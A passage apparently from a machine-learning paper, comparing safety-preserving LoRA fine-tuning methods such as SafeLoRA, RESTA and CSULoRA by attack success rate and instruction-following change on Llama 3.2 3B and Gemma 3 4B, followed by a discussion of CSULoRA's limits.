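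| Method | Attack success, Llama 3.2 3B | IFEval change, Llama | Attack success, Gemma 3 4B | IFEval change, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.6% | 0 | 48.9% | 0 |
| SafeLoRA | 62.1% | −2.1 | 4.0% | +0.6 |
| SPLoRA | 52.3% | −1.8 | 50.2% | +2.4 |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | −1.4 | 54.6% | +0.6 |
| AlignGuard | 71.5% | −1.2 | 49.2% | 0.0 |
| RESTA | 5.2% | −16.5 | 6.5% | −20.9 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | −3.8 | 1.4% | +1.4 |

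Only RESTA and CSULoRA restored safety on both models. RESTA severely reduced instruction following, leaving both models worse at it than before any fine-tuning. CSULoRA reduced it by 3.8 points on Llama and not at all on Gemma. The other methods used default or recommended settings, so tuning might improve them, and a smaller safety vector might lessen RESTA's harm to instruction following.

CSULoRA protects safety that was already in the model, and it may not work as well when the safety came from a small adapter. If alignment consisted of a rank-16 adapter, CSULoRA would find at most 16 alignment directions, out of thousands, on each side of a matrix. Nearly all of an unrelated coding or mathematics adapter would then fall in the block that matches those directions on neither side, which the formula would shrink to about 5 percent of its size. This would preserve the safety adapter but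 probably remove most of the new skill.
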